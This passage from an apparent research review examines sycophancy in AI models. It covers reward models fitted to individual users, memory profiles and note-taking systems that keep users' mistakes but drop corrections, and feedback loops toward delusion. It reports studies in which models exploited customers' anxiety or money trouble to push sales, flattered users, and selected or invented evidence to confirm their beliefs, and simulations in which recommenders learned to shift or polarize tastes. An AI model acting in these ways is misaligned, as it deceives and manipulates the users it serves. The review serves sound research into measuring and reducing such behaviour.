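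Fourteen of the models pushed the company's option, and 12 used customers' distress or money trouble to do so. The goal made the newest Gemini model in the test use customers' situations to persuade them more often. This increase was 19 percentage points larger for anxious customers than for calm ones, and 22 points larger for customers short of money than for those who weren't. The two newest GPT models showed no significant targeting. One of them almost never pushed the company's option, so a capable model doesn't necessarily exploit people.

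This study shows that many recent models can already turn a customer's disclosed weakness into a sales argument, but it doesn't show that user feedback would teach them to do so. It also suggests why filtering such replies out of training data is difficult. When Jiang and colleagues asked general-purpose language models to tell exploitative sales pitches from ordinary ones, the best averaged about 62% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. Smaller models trained for the task reached 79% from the reply alone and 83% when they could also read the customer's message.

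### Evidence from real reactions

Meta has trained a model on reactions from real users. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) built a reward model to predict whether users would react to a reply from Meta's assistant with a heart emoji. They combined it with reward models for helpfulness and safety.

In a live test, the version with the most weight on hearts received 28% more of them, an increase from about 100 to 128 per 100,000 replies. Its helpfulness score fell by 16%, and its safety score also fell. Its tone became more cheerful, and it sometimes ended conversations for no reason. Users often leave a heart when they say goodbye, so the share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.7% to 2.8%.

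The gains were largest in role-play, relationship support and companionship. People in these conversations may be more open to flattery than people asking for a recipe, or they may just use more hearts. Han and colleagues used one reward model for everyone and did not check whether some users received worse advice than others, so the test neither confirms nor rules out targeting.

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used an automated tool to analyze 1.5 million Claude conversations and found signs of severe vulnerability in about one in 300, which gives some idea of how many vulnerable users there might be. If one user in 300 were susceptible and the model identified 90% of them, flattery would be a net gain in the earlier example only if the model mistakenly flattered fewer than 0.3% of other users. Vulnerability is only a rough guide to susceptibility, though, because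 vulnerable people won't always reward bad advice and people who seem untroubled sometimes will.

Sharma and colleagues also found that, among conversations with user feedback, those that risked distorting the user's beliefs, values or actions received a thumbs-up more often than average. This is evidence that potentially harmful answers can win approval, but it doesn't show that the harmful part caused the approval. Users may be quicker to praise any answer about a personal problem.

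### A reward model for each person

In all these studies, the model had to infer from the conversation or a profile how a user might react. A company could instead record each user's ratings and fit a reward model to them. The simplest way is to train a separate reward model for each user, but most users don't leave enough ratings for that.

Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, propose a method that needs fewer. Their reward model first learns a set of features from many people's choices. Each person then gets their own weights, so that

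reward = weight 1 × feature 1 + weight 2 × feature 2 + …

For a new user, the system keeps the features fixed and only has to find the weights that best explain a few of that user's choices.

Learned features have no names, but a simple example could use two, accuracy and agreement with the user. A correction scores 1 for accuracy and 0 for agreement, while a flattering answer scores 0 for accuracy and 1 for agreement.

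| | Weight on accuracy | Weight on agreement | Answer with the higher reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carla | 0.9 | 0.3 | Correction |
| Dan | 0.4 | 0.7 | Flattery |
| Average of the two | 0.65 | 0.5 | Correction |

If training uses the average weights, the correction gets a higher reward than flattery no matter who is asking, but if it uses each person's own weights, the model learns to correct Carla and flatter Dan. Dan's past ratings already show that he likes agreement, so he doesn't have to reveal it in the conversation.

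Barreto and colleagues argue for fitting models to individual users with the example of a subjective question on which 51% of people prefer one answer and 49% prefer the other. Giving everyone the same answer disappoints nearly half of them, while a model that can tell users apart can satisfy them all. This is a good argument when the question is a matter of taste, but if the question is factual and 49% of people prefer the false answer, the same method would give them that answer.

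*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) acknowledges this danger while arguing for personalization. It points out that advertising and propaganda traditionally have to appeal to many people at once, but a model that knows one person's biases and emotional weaknesses can tailor its persuasion to them.

### What fitting individuals costs

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *When Personalization Meets Reality*, measured how training a reward model on individual users' preferences affects its ability to recognize safe and well-reasoned answers. They started with a model that developers had already trained to favor such answers.

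On two datasets with simulated users, the reward models became better at predicting what each user liked, but their scores for safety and reasoning fell by up to 20%. On the third dataset, where five real people compared summaries of Reddit posts, these scores hardly changed. The five people mostly agreed with each other, so an individual model had little to learn.

The stable result for the Reddit data suggests that further training alone doesn't damage a reward model. The damage seems to come from learning preferences that differ strongly between people, but the two datasets where it appeared used artificial preferences, and one was designed to give users opposite tastes. Dong and colleagues also tested reward models rather than finished assistants, and they didn't test for sycophancy. A reward model that is worse at recognizing safe answers would probably train a less safe assistant, but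 the size of this effect is unknown.

Reward models are also still poor at predicting individual taste. In *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), three versions of the Skywork reward model picked the answer that suited a particular user 61–72% of the time, and larger models were not consistently better. Kirk and colleagues found that real people only slightly preferred a model fitted to their own ratings. Poor predictions limit how precisely a company can target anyone. But a liking for agreement may be easier to predict than a taste in travel advice, because it can show up in conversations on any subject.

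### A separate model for each user

Companies could go further and personalize the model that writes the answers. They could train a separate adapter on each user's reactions and load it whenever that user logs in. An adapter is a small set of extra weights that changes how a shared model behaves, so companies wouldn't need to copy the whole model for every user.

An adapter trained for one user would remove the need to detect susceptible users. In the earlier example, flattery had to gain enough approval from some people to make up for mistakes with others. An adapter has only one user, so the susceptible share is either 0% or 100%, and nobody else's disapproval counts against flattery. Williams and colleagues expect user-specific models to make the problem worse for this reason, though they did not test any. Such a model would also be harder to inspect, because testing the shared version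 would not show what one person's adapter had learned.

A shortage of ratings might slow this learning. In Dong and colleagues' experiments with simulated users, the best method for new users needed 30 to 300 comparisons to approach the accuracy of a reward model trained on far more data. At Meta's rate of one heart per 1,000 replies, an average user would need to read 30,000 replies to leave 30 hearts. Companies have more plentiful signals, such as whether a user continues the conversation or comes back the next day, but these are less informative about any particular answer.

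The most direct test would be to train two copies of the same assistant on the same people's ratings, one on the pooled ratings and the other with an adapter for each person. Researchers could then ask both copies factual questions on which those people held false beliefs, and count how often each copy corrected those beliefs. Neither Williams and colleagues nor Dong and colleagues made this comparison. Repeating the questions across several subjects would also be useful, because someone who wants reassurance about a business plan may still want to be corrected about a medicine.

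## What memory and user profiles do to answers

Training on a person's ratings changes a model's weights, but adding a memory profile doesn't, and deleting the profile removes its effect. If a model already tends to agree with people, a profile can reveal a user's beliefs when the question doesn't, but the profile can't create that tendency.

Suppose a model wrongly agrees with 40% of mistaken users when its input reveals what they believe, and with none otherwise. If users' questions reveal their belief 30% of the time, the model wrongly agrees with 12% of mistaken users. If a user profile raises that share from 30% to 80%, the model wrongly agrees with 32% of them, even though it still agrees with 40% of those whose belief is revealed.

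*PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites instructions extracted from ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, which suggest that these assistants usually add a fixed set of memories at the start of each conversation. The model then receives notes about a user's diet, job and politics even when they are irrelevant to the question.

### Two weeks of real conversations

Most studies of memory use invented users. Jain, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, instead recruited 38 American college students, who used the researchers' chatbot for two weeks and sent it an average of 90 queries each. The researchers then tested how models answered new questions with and without context from these conversations.

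Ten of the questions asked for personal advice. They came from Reddit posts where the community had judged the poster to be in the wrong, and each ended with a question like "Was I wrong?" An answer counted as sycophantic only if it never suggested that the user had done anything wrong. The table shows how often answers were sycophantic with no context, and the change in percentage points when the model also read a student's conversations or a memory profile made from them.

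| Model | No context | With conversations | With memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | No significant change |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |

The researchers also tried machine-written conversations about facts and writing tasks, which contained nothing about any student. These still raised sycophancy by 15 points in Llama 4 Scout, 9 in Gemini 2.5 Pro and 5 in GPT 4.1 Mini. For these models, much of the effect of real conversations may come from having any conversation in context. Llama's figures are unreliable because it produced gibberish with 55% of the machine-written contexts and 38% of the real ones, and the researchers excluded those cases.

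The profiles came with an instruction to personalize the answer, which may also have contributed to their large effect, since a model could treat it as a request for support. How well the model understood a student's personality made no significant difference. That makes sense for these questions, because a model doesn't need a profile to predict that most people who ask "Was I wrong?" would like to hear "no".

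The political questions contained no such clue. Each was a request to explain one policy that the US government could adopt on a subject such as immigration or taxes. Students rated from 1 to 4 how closely each explanation reflected their own views. They also rated the model's guess about their politics from −2 (very inaccurate) to +2 (very accurate), with 0 if it declined to guess.

On average, reading a student's conversations didn't bring a model's explanations significantly closer to the student's views. But each extra point of accuracy in the model's guess about those views went with explanations 0.20 points closer for Claude Sonnet 4 and 0.12 points closer for GPT 4.1 Mini, the only two models in this part of the study. Compared with no guess, a very accurate guess went with explanations 0.40 and 0.24 points closer, respectively. A model can't adapt an explanation to an opinion it hasn't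 identified, and a wrong guess may move the explanation away from the student's views.

This is evidence of tailoring rather than untruthfulness. A model can explain a conservative policy to a conservative without saying anything false, although someone who hears only about policies they already like will get a partial picture.

### Matching and mismatched profiles

Bhattacharjee and colleagues used invented people, which let them change one thing at a time. They wrote 3,298 messages, each designed to draw agreement from a particular person, and gave them to 14 models. Before the message, the model read a one-paragraph profile, a text of more than 20,000 words, both or neither. The table gives the change in inappropriate agreement compared with reading neither.

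| What the model read before the message | Change (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| The person's profile | +6.97 |
| A very different person's profile | +0.35 (not significant) |
| Technical text | −1.45 |
| The person's earlier conversations | +1.70 |
| A very different person's earlier conversations | +2.2 |
| The person's profile, then technical text | +2.42 |
| The person's profile, then their earlier conversations | +3.53 |

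The mismatched profile shows that a personal description makes models more agreeable only if its details fit the person whose claim the model is judging. The technical text, a series of questions and answers about mathematics, science and coding, shows that length does not explain the effect.

The conversations work differently from the profiles. A stranger's conversations raised agreement slightly more than the user's own, so the effect can't depend on knowing the user. Perhaps a long personal chat sets a friendly tone that the model keeps up.

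The profile's effect also depended on its distance from the message. It added 6.97 points when it came directly before the message, but 3.87 when the technical text separated them. An assistant may therefore be more sycophantic when its notes are right next to the user's question than when they are far above it.

The matching profile raised inappropriate agreement in every model, by between 0.3 points (Claude 4.6 Opus) and 21.4 points (GPT-4o Mini). On factual claims, the average rate rose by 5.15 points from 16.57%. The increase was slightly larger for people whose descriptions suggested they liked others to agree with them, though this comes from a later analysis the experiment wasn't designed for.

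In *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, Kelley and Riedl (2026) gave nine models descriptions of users and found no systematic increase in agreement with wrong answers to factual questions. This seems to contradict the previous finding, but they chose each user's age, education, personality and other traits at random. A description of someone as 45 and outgoing doesn't indicate which wrong answer they would like, so these descriptions resemble the mismatched profile, which also had little effect.

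The descriptions did make the models' tone more emotionally supportive. In personal advice, the models became more likely to challenge how users framed their problems, while in debates they became more open to the user's position. When users were at fault in a conflict, the descriptions didn't make the models more likely to excuse them. The models weren't instructed to personalize, which supports the suspicion that an instruction to do so caused part of the large increases in Jain and colleagues' study. But the two studies used different models and profiles, so the comparison is only suggestive.

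### How a correction gets lost

Some developers use a memory system, which extracts short notes from earlier conversations, stores them and adds them to later questions. *Recalling Too Well* (Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues, 2026) tested three commercial memory systems, Mem0, MemOS and Zep, on a benchmark called MIST.

In the main version, a simulated user stated a mistaken belief and stuck to it while an assistant politely corrected them. A model then answered a multiple-choice question on the same subject, given either the whole conversation or only a memory system's notes on it. The researchers counted how often the model switched to the user's wrong answer on questions it had answered correctly with no context. The table shows the results for moral questions.

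| Model | Whole conversation | Mem0 | MemOS | Zep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 6.1% | 41.0% | 34.6% | 17.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.6% | 40.2% | 22.3% | 15.9% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 6.4% | 55.3% | 47.9% | 21.0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 16.2% | 69.8% | 61.1% | 31.8% |
| MiniMax 2.5 | 9.1% | 46.7% | 30.6% | 17.3% |

The effect was much smaller on science and medicine questions. GPT-5.2 switched 1.5% of the time with the whole conversation and 2.8–4.3% with notes. The largest increase was in Qwen 3.5 with Mem0, from 3.5% to 14.4%. Across both sets of questions, models did worse with notes than with the whole conversation in 29 of 30 comparisons.

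Bensal and colleagues trace much of the problem to extracting notes from conversations. A note may keep a user's mistake but leave out the correction. If an assistant tells Ana that trade hardly changed and she doesn't accept it, the note might include only her belief that the lane raised trade.

Results from varying the earlier conversation support this explanation. With Mem0, models switched to the user's moral view 43.7% of the time when the earlier assistant had supported that view and 42.1% when it had firmly challenged it. Mem0's notes included almost nothing about the challenge. With Zep, which seems to keep more of what the assistant said, a challenge lowered the rate from 24.8% to 15.7%. When the user had admitted the mistake, the rate with Mem0 fell to 6.9%, presumably because the correction then came from the user.

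Ordinary summaries led to only about half as many switches as the notes, so shortening the conversation isn't the main problem. Labeling an entire conversation as memories also raised the rate on moral questions from 12.6% to 21.4%, even though the conversation still included the corrections.

Xiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *MemSyco-Bench*, attribute more of the problem to how models use what they read. DeepSeek-V4-Flash answered 74.3% of the benchmark's factual questions correctly with no memory, 61.7% with the full earlier dialogue, and 56–63% with seven different memory systems. The full dialogue lowered accuracy nearly as much as the memory systems' notes did, so poor extraction can't be the whole explanation. In tests of three memory systems with a smaller model, 61–62% of errors occurred even though the system had retrieved the relevant information. A more complete note helps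 only if the model treats it as a record of what someone believes and not as evidence that the belief is true.

*OP-Bench* (Hu, Long and colleagues, 2026) found that adding memory lowered models' scores by 26.2–61.1%. That range is a poor measure of sycophancy, because more than half of the 1,700 test items concern repetitive answers and others concern irrelevant personal remarks. Only 100 items test whether a model accepts a false factual claim. On those, GPT-4o-mini scored 81 out of 100 without memory and 38–44 with it, while Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 89 to 56–62. The paper also found that memory systems retrieved notes even when they were irrelevant to the question, and that models gave the notes more than twice as much attention as the question, after adjusting for length.

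The notes may also be false. *The Personalization Mirage* (2026) reports that users never communicated nearly half of what personalized models "knew" about them. In a small pilot, five models removed only 0.4–5% of their earlier inferences when updating a profile, though they had been instructed to preserve existing content. An assistant relying on a false inference could flatter a user for an opinion the user has never held.

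### Repairing memory without deleting it

Turning memory off is the simplest way to reduce sycophancy, but it also removes useful information. In *Defense-in-Depth for LLMs* (2026), removing all memory strongly reduced sycophancy but also made answers much less accurate. A filter that selected which memories to pass on preserved much more accuracy and still reduced sycophancy on factual questions in every model tested.

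Bensal and colleagues tried three changes to Mem0. They also checked whether each change made the system worse at recalling facts from long conversations.

| Version | Switched to the user's wrong moral answer | Switched to the user's wrong science answer | Correct on the recall test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Mem0 | 41.0% | 4.3% | 73.6% |
| Warning that memories may be mistaken | 26.5% | 2.4% | 72.6% |
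| Notes drawn from both sides of the conversation | 20.3% | 2.2% | 75.2% |
| Summaries instead of notes | 12.8% | 1.3% | 75.7% |

Summaries worked best, but the moral rate was still about twice the 6.1% rate with the whole conversation. The researchers don't recommend either the summaries or the modified Mem0 as a finished product. To make Mem0 read the assistant's side, they had labeled the assistant's messages as the user's, so some notes recorded the correction as another of the user's beliefs. The summaries couldn't reconcile new information with old and would probably get worse as conversations accumulated.

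Warning a model about its memory can make it worse at tasks where it should use that memory, and a recall test may not detect this. When Xiang and colleagues told DeepSeek-V4-Flash to use memory only when appropriate, it got better at following evidence that conflicted with a memory, but 13–21 points worse at tasks where it should have used the memory, such as recommendations. Asking the model "Are you sure?" lowered its average performance with every system they tried.

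Hu and colleagues found a similar trade-off when they tested five ways of checking or condensing memories after retrieval. The methods that reduced misuse most, by up to 20%, often made the assistant worse at recalling what users had told it. The gentler methods preserved recall but reduced misuse by no more than 6.7%.

A developer can also intervene before the assistant saves anything. *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (2026) found that editing the saved note, or firmly instructing the assistant not to save one, reduced failures to the level seen within a single session. These methods suit a mistaken belief about vaccines better than a food allergy, which the assistant should remember, but it is hard to tell the two kinds of information apart automatically.

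### Is it really flattery?

Invented users are a weakness of this research. Bhattacharjee and colleagues acknowledge that theirs express preferences more clearly and consistently than real people do, and that the messages were designed to suit them, so the effects are probably smaller in ordinary use. Pulipaka and colleagues searched for combinations of memories and questions that made models fail. Their median failure rate of 97% across 18 models shows that such combinations are easy to find, but it doesn't measure how often users run into them. Jain and colleagues did find large effects in real conversations, but they studied only 38 students and built their own memory profile because companies don't give outside researchers direct access to their memory features.

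Using language models as judges is a smaller problem. The judge in Jain and colleagues' study matched the majority of human reviewers on 81.5% of a sample of answers. Errors at that rate could distort the size of an effect, but random errors wouldn't create a 45-point difference between two sets of answers. MIST doesn't have this problem because its questions are multiple choice.

The objection that these studies mistake legitimate adaptation for flattery is more serious for MIST. Its largest effects are on moral questions, where a model that follows the user's stated principles might be respecting their values. The researchers chose dilemmas on which most people agree, which weakens the objection but doesn't eliminate it. The objection doesn't apply when a model switches to the wrong answer on a medical question, but the increases there were mostly a few percentage points.

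Some errors caused by a user's history may have little to do with pleasing anyone. Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *When Personalization Misleads*, study cases where a model answers a factual question correctly without a user's history and wrongly with it. The history may push the model towards a familiar topic or name even if the user doesn't want to hear it. They propose a method that looks for signs of this in the model's internal activity, then weakens or removes the history's influence. It raised a combined score for factual and personalized questions by more than 50% on average.

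Sun and colleagues also ran a simulation in which small language models learned facts by questioning larger ones. The small models were 10.5% less accurate on average when the larger model used a personal history. Real students might notice an odd answer or check it elsewhere. But a wrong answer misinforms a person whether the history made the answer flattering or just interfered with it.

The problem persists in some newer models. User profiles hardly changed the answers of GPT 5.1 and Claude 4.6 Opus, but with the Mem0 memory system, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 switched to the user's moral answer about 40% of the time. Good results with one kind of memory are therefore weak evidence of good results with another.

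### The same question under different profiles

A more direct test is to ask a model the same factual question under different profiles and compare the answers. The question should have a known answer, and its wording shouldn't reveal what the user believes. Suppose a researcher asks how the cycle lane affected trade, repeating the question 100 times with no profile, 100 times with Ana's and 100 times with Ben's, and gets these answers.

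| Profile | "Trade rose" | "Trade hardly changed" (true) | "Trade fell" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 90 | 5 |
| Ana, who cycles | 25 | 72 | 3 |
| Ben, who owns a shop | 3 | 72 | 25 |

The profiles raise the error rate from 10% to 28%. Someone who pooled Ana's and Ben's answers would find 28 errors in each direction and might conclude that the model was unbiased. Comparing Ana's answers with Ben's shows that the model misleads each of them in the direction they prefer.

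Repeating each question is essential because models often vary their answers even for the same user. *ConsistencyAI* (2025) found that most models' answers differed more between personas than between repeats for the same persona. The differences were mainly in emphasis, and many models kept naming much the same people, places and organizations. A test that checks only for such names could miss an answer like the one about the café, where every statement is true but the rent is missing.

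The test also needs profiles that relate to the question in different ways. *Who's Asking?* (2025) found that profiles related to the topic could improve factual answers, while describing the user as credulous or adversarial could make them worse. An irrelevant profile would show whether any personal text at all affects the model's answers. A few questions that depend on the profile, such as which antibiotic is safe for a user with an allergy, would identify a model that gives consistent answers only because it ignores memory.

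Companies could run this test with the profiles their assistants use, answering consenting users' factual questions once with their own profile and once with a stranger's. An assistant could also run a version of it during a conversation. Jain and colleagues suggest that models could detect sycophancy by comparing an answer with one written without the user's context. The assistant could send the personalized answer if only the tone differed, but if the facts differed, it would have to check whether the profile had supplied relevant information or only an opinion to agree with.

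## How answers and beliefs can reinforce each other over time

Asking the same question under different profiles tests an assistant at one moment, but people may talk to one for months. Suppose Ana, who believes the cycle lane has raised trade, keeps asking the assistant about it. Her belief and the assistant's flattery could strengthen each other in three ways.

- In the belief loop, Ana's belief shapes the answer, the answer strengthens her belief, and she asks her next question more confidently.
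- In the memory loop, she thanks the assistant for an agreeable answer, the assistant saves a note that she likes encouragement, and the note makes later answers more agreeable.
- In the training loop, the developer trains its next model on reactions from Ana and many other users, and the new model flatters everyone more.

Parts of each loop are visible in deployed assistants, but the step that would make it keep growing is harder to observe.

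| Loop | Documented in deployed assistants | Still conjecture |
|---|---|---|
| Belief | In logs of delusional conversations, each side's messages help predict the other's | The assistant's replies cause the belief to grow, including in ordinary users |
| Memory | Assistants save notes from past chats, and in tests such notes often make models more agreeable | Users' reactions make the notes, and then the answers, steadily more flattering |
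| Training | OpenAI trained GPT-4o partly on users' clicks and released a more sycophantic version | Flattery changes users' feedback in ways that make the next model more flattering still |

OpenAI withdrew that version of GPT-4o within days, so nobody knows what its users' feedback would have done to the next one. Better evidence of a lasting effect comes from a recommender system. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) reports a large randomized field experiment with a temporary campaign on a real platform. The campaign changed what users engaged with, the algorithm learned from their behavior, and engagement stayed higher after the campaign ended.

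### How a rational user can be misled

The belief loop doesn't require a gullible user. Suppose Ana starts at even odds on whether the lane raised trade. She suggests that it did, and the assistant agrees. She thinks such a reply is 1.5 times as likely if the lane raised trade as if it didn't, and she treats each one as independent evidence, so each agreeing reply multiplies her odds by 1.5.

| Agreeing replies | Odds that the lane raised trade | Ana's confidence |
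|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 1 | 1.5 to 1 | 60% |
| 3 | 3.4 to 1 | 77% |
| 5 | 7.6 to 1 | 88% |
| 12 | 130 to 1 | 99% |

If the assistant would have agreed whatever the facts were, the correct ratio is 1, and her confidence should have stayed at 50%. Ana's arithmetic is right, but she is wrong about how the assistant produces its replies. Suppose half the replies are flattery and the other half report honest evidence, which supports the truth 60% of the time. The correct ratio is then (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4) ≈ 1.14, and five agreeing replies should raise her confidence to about 66%.

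*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) models such conversations using the same ratio of 1.5. The user starts out considering two opposing claims equally likely, such as that vaccines are safe and that they are dangerous. In each of 100 rounds she states one of them, and the more confident she is of a claim, the more often she states it. The chatbot sees two pieces of evidence, each with a 60% chance of supporting the truth. In an impartial round, it reports one at random. In a sycophantic round, it reports whatever evidence best supports the claim she has just stated, inventing it if necessary. The researchers counted how often she became 99% confident of the false claim.

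In simulations of 10,000 conversations at each level of sycophancy, simulated users very rarely became confident in a false claim when the chatbot was impartial, but did so significantly more often when only 10% of rounds were sycophantic. When every round was sycophantic, half the users ended up convinced of the false claim, and which half depended on the opinion they happened to voice first. A chatbot that invented evidence at random misled fewer users, because the evidence it invented didn't depend on their opinions.

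Limiting the chatbot to true statements reduced the problem but didn't eliminate it. Each piece of evidence has a 40% chance of supporting the false claim, so an impartial chatbot presents evidence for that claim 40% of the time. A chatbot that can choose between two pieces has at least one that supports the claim 1 − 0.6² = 64% of the time. A user who keeps voicing the false claim will therefore hear more evidence for it than against it, all of it true. The café answer also misled its reader by selecting true statements.

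The researchers also modeled users who know that the chatbot may be sycophantic and try to work out how often. These users were misled much less often, but sycophancy in 10–50% of rounds still made them more likely to be misled. At higher levels, they noticed it and stopped trusting the replies. Users found sycophancy harder to detect when the chatbot selected true statements than when it made things up, so a chatbot limited to true statements misled them more often than one that could lie.

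For these informed users, the remaining risk is small. If a user starts at even odds and understands the chatbot's strategy, then by probability theory her chance of reaching 99% confidence in a false claim is at most about 1%, averaged over the levels of sycophancy she considered possible. But even a small rate can affect many people. Chandra and colleagues quote OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who pointed out that 0.1% of a billion users is a million people. Unlike the simulated users, real ones don't calculate this carefully, but they can get information elsewhere.

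### More confidence without more knowledge

In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) analyze an assistant that chooses examples as if the user's hypothesis were true, so the examples look just as the user expects. They prove that the average belief in each hypothesis across many users stays the same, so the group gets no closer to the truth. But each user is likely to become surer of whichever hypothesis they mentioned.

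In an experiment testing this, 557 participants saw the number sequence 2-4-6 and had three rounds to work out the rule behind it. The rule was that all three numbers are even, but it is easy to guess something narrower, such as "increases by 2". After each guess, GPT-5.1 provided another sequence. Participants rated their confidence from 0 to 100.

| How GPT-5.1 chose sequences | Found the rule | Average change in confidence |
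|---|---|---|
| From a list of random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| Told to contradict the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| Told to confirm the guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| No instructions on how to choose | 5.9% | +5.4 |

Someone who guessed "increases by 2" and then saw 8-10-12 learned almost nothing but felt more certain. GPT-5.1 had much the same effect without special instructions as it did when told to confirm guesses. Its default responses could have come from processing a guess as a request for an example that fits, rather than from a tendency to please users. The confidence figures are less reliable for the group shown random sequences, because 16.1% of that group gave no final rating, compared with 1.8% of the group whose guesses were confirmed.

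### Systems that gain by changing what people want

In these models, the assistant follows the user's opinion and does not aim to steer it. A system that earns more when users hold certain opinions or tastes could gain by steering users toward them.

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) explains how this incentive arises. Some tastes are easier to satisfy, perhaps because more content exists for them or because people with those tastes choose more predictably. If training rewards long-term engagement, a recommender can get more of it by moving users towards those tastes.

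The researchers trained recommenders on simulated users, then scored the items users chose against three sets of tastes: the users' tastes at the time, their original tastes, and the tastes they would have developed under random recommendations. Higher scores are better.

| Recommender trained for | Tastes at the time | Original tastes | Tastes after random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate engagement | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
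| Long-term engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-term engagement, with a penalty for shifting tastes | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

A company that measured only current satisfaction would choose the recommender trained for long-term engagement, which scores worst by the other two standards. The recommender trained for immediate engagement also shifted users' tastes, but less. In the simulation, the penalty largely solved the problem but somewhat reduced engagement.

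Carroll and colleagues designed the simulation so that shifting users' tastes would be rewarded, and they warn that real users are more complicated. Choosing a baseline is also difficult, because a penalty for any departure from a person's original views would discourage an assistant from correcting a false belief. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) similarly proposes limits on how far and how fast a system may shift someone's preferences from a baseline, and acknowledges that the right baseline depends on culture and stage of life.

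In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) simulated a political feed that showed each user 30 posts from left-wing, centrist or right-wing sources. They assumed that partisan users become more partisan when they see posts from the other side. The algorithm learned to test a left-wing user's reactions first, then show mostly right-wing posts, and finally switch to left-wing posts, which the user now clicked on more often. It did the reverse with right-wing users. It showed centrists what they already liked, because it couldn't polarize them.

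A strongly left-wing user in the simulation initially clicks on 40% of left-wing posts and 10% of right-wing ones, so 30 left-wing posts would get 12 clicks. If seeing eight right-wing posts first were enough to raise the user's click rate on left-wing posts to 75%, the highest level the simulation allows, the same number of posts would get about 17.3 clicks, with 0.8 from the eight right-wing posts and 16.5 from the 22 left-wing posts that followed.

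A cruder policy did about as well. It showed random posts for the first third and then stuck with the source that had earned the most clicks. The researchers see this as evidence that a feed can succeed without deliberately polarizing people, though random posts would have polarized some of these users too. They acknowledge that the simulation is far simpler than a real feed.

Neither study tested an assistant. Training that rewards only the rating of a single reply does little to encourage an assistant to sacrifice approval now for more approval later. Training that also rewards it when users come back the next month would encourage this more. For example, the assistant might be rewarded for making Ana more dependent on reassurance.

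### Conversations that became delusional

In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) studied 391,562 messages from the chat logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm from using chatbots. Many of them came from a support group. A language model labeled the messages, and its labels matched those of the majority of human reviewers 77.9% of the time.

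More than 70% of the chatbots' messages were sycophantic, and 37.5% attributed grand significance to the user or their ideas. Conversations continued on average more than twice as long after either side expressed romantic interest as they did after other messages. One user created something like a memory loop by hand, asking the chatbot for a message that would preserve its personality, then pasting it into new conversations and repeatedly revising it. The chatbot eventually claimed that the message had caused "emergent behavior".

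These logs can't show how common such conversations are, because the researchers looked for people who had been harmed and excluded logs without signs of delusion. The researchers also had no comparison group, so they couldn't tell whether a person who was already becoming delusional would have followed the same path with a less agreeable chatbot.

*The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026) investigated this possibility using nearly the same messages. A chatbot's delusional messages helped predict the user's later ones even after accounting for the user's own earlier messages, which wouldn't be expected if chatbots merely echoed their users. The user's influence on the chatbot was strong but faded quickly, while the chatbot's influence on the user was weaker at first but lasted longer.

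Over whole conversations, the chatbot's own earlier messages had the largest influence, on average roughly tripling the odds that its next message would endorse a delusion. The other three kinds of influence (user on chatbot, chatbot on user, and user on themselves) multiplied the odds by only about 1.3 to 1.5. Approval is therefore a less complete explanation, because a chatbot that sticks to what it has already said can sustain a false belief even if training never rewarded it for pleasing anyone.

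Prediction is weaker evidence of influence than an experiment. When a user returns to a favorite theory, delusional messages from both sides could become more likely for a while, even if neither side influenced the other. But an experiment that deliberately encouraged delusions would be unethical.

*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) tested how other models, including newer ones, would have replied at points in these conversations, using 589 excerpts from 18 people's logs. The original replies showed the delusional behavior under study 86.2% of the time. The rate was 15.6% for GPT-5.4 but 70.0% for a version of Grok 4.20 without reasoning. GPT-4o had written most of the original replies, but its rate was only 50.3% when the researchers ran it again. They had chosen excerpts where the original replies were harmful, so some drop was likely even without a better model. The test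 also left out memory and other features of the original products. The 50.3% rate is therefore a fairer baseline than 86.2% for judging GPT-5.4.

Longer conversations made some behaviors worse. With 350 more earlier messages in the conversation, the rate of failing to discourage self-harm when a user expressed suicidal thoughts rose from 30.0% to 41.1%. But the test collected only single replies, so a new reply could not change what the user wrote next. A model that corrected the user early on might have prevented the later messages, which this test could not measure.

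### Three weeks of personal advice

Most users never have conversations like these. *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) studied ordinary adults in the United States who wanted advice. In the first study, 228 people said they valued emotional support and recognition of their strengths more from someone close to them than from an AI. In the second, 391 people discussed a personal situation with GPT-4o, which was instructed to be either sycophantic or neutral. They rated the sycophantic version higher on both kinds of support, but not significantly higher on practical advice.

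A third study measured how such a conversation affected 592 people's expectations of a friend, partner or relative. Those who had talked to the sycophantic version expected to need more effort to make that person understand them (by 0.18 standard deviations). They also felt more strongly that they had already discussed the problem enough (by 0.26 standard deviations).

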